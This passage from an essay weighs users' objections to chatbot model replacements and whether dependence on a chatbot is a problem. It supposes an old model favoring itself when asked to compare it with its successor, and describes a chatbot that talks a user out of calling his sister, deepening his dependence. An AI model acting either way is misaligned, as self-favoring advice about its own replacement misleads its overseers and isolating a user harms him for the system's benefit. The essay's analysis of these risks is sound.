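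Users who object to a model's replacement may be right that the new one is worse, or may dislike having no choice. Blind comparisons can test the first explanation, and a period with both models available can help test the second. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, Axios reported that paying users could keep the previous one for three months. A company could use such a period to see whether people who try the new model for a few weeks still want the old one. It could also ask the old model to compare the two, swapping their names half the time. If the old model consistently favored whichever one had its own name, its advice about its replacement would be unreliable, though the cause could be a general tendency to praise its maker's current product.

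### Needing something good

One objection is that treating people's attachment to a chatbot as a warning sign is patronising, because needing something isn't necessarily a problem. Many people need glasses, and opticians aren't accused of making them dependent. A diabetic needs insulin much more than Colin needs ChatGPT, and that need is entirely healthy. Friends are hard to lose because they matter. On this view, a developer that tried to make its chatbot easy to give up would be making it worse.

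The objection is right about a system that people need only because it helps them. If ChatGPT saves Colin four hours a day and he has good friends, the sensible response is to keep the service reliable and give him plenty of notice before changing it. Even then, his need gives the company some power over him. The company could raise the price, and it would find it harder to withdraw a model with a serious fault if a million people felt they could not manage without it. People who need insulin face similar risks, but they also have doctors, regulators and more than one manufacturer.

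The objection that people also rely on glasses is much weaker when a system creates part of the need, because glasses do not worsen their owner's eyesight. A chatbot that talks a user out of calling his sister may comfort him no more than it did a year ago, but he needs it more because he now has nobody else to call. Asking him whether he values the chatbot would not show whether it created part of that need, because he would sincerely say yes either way.
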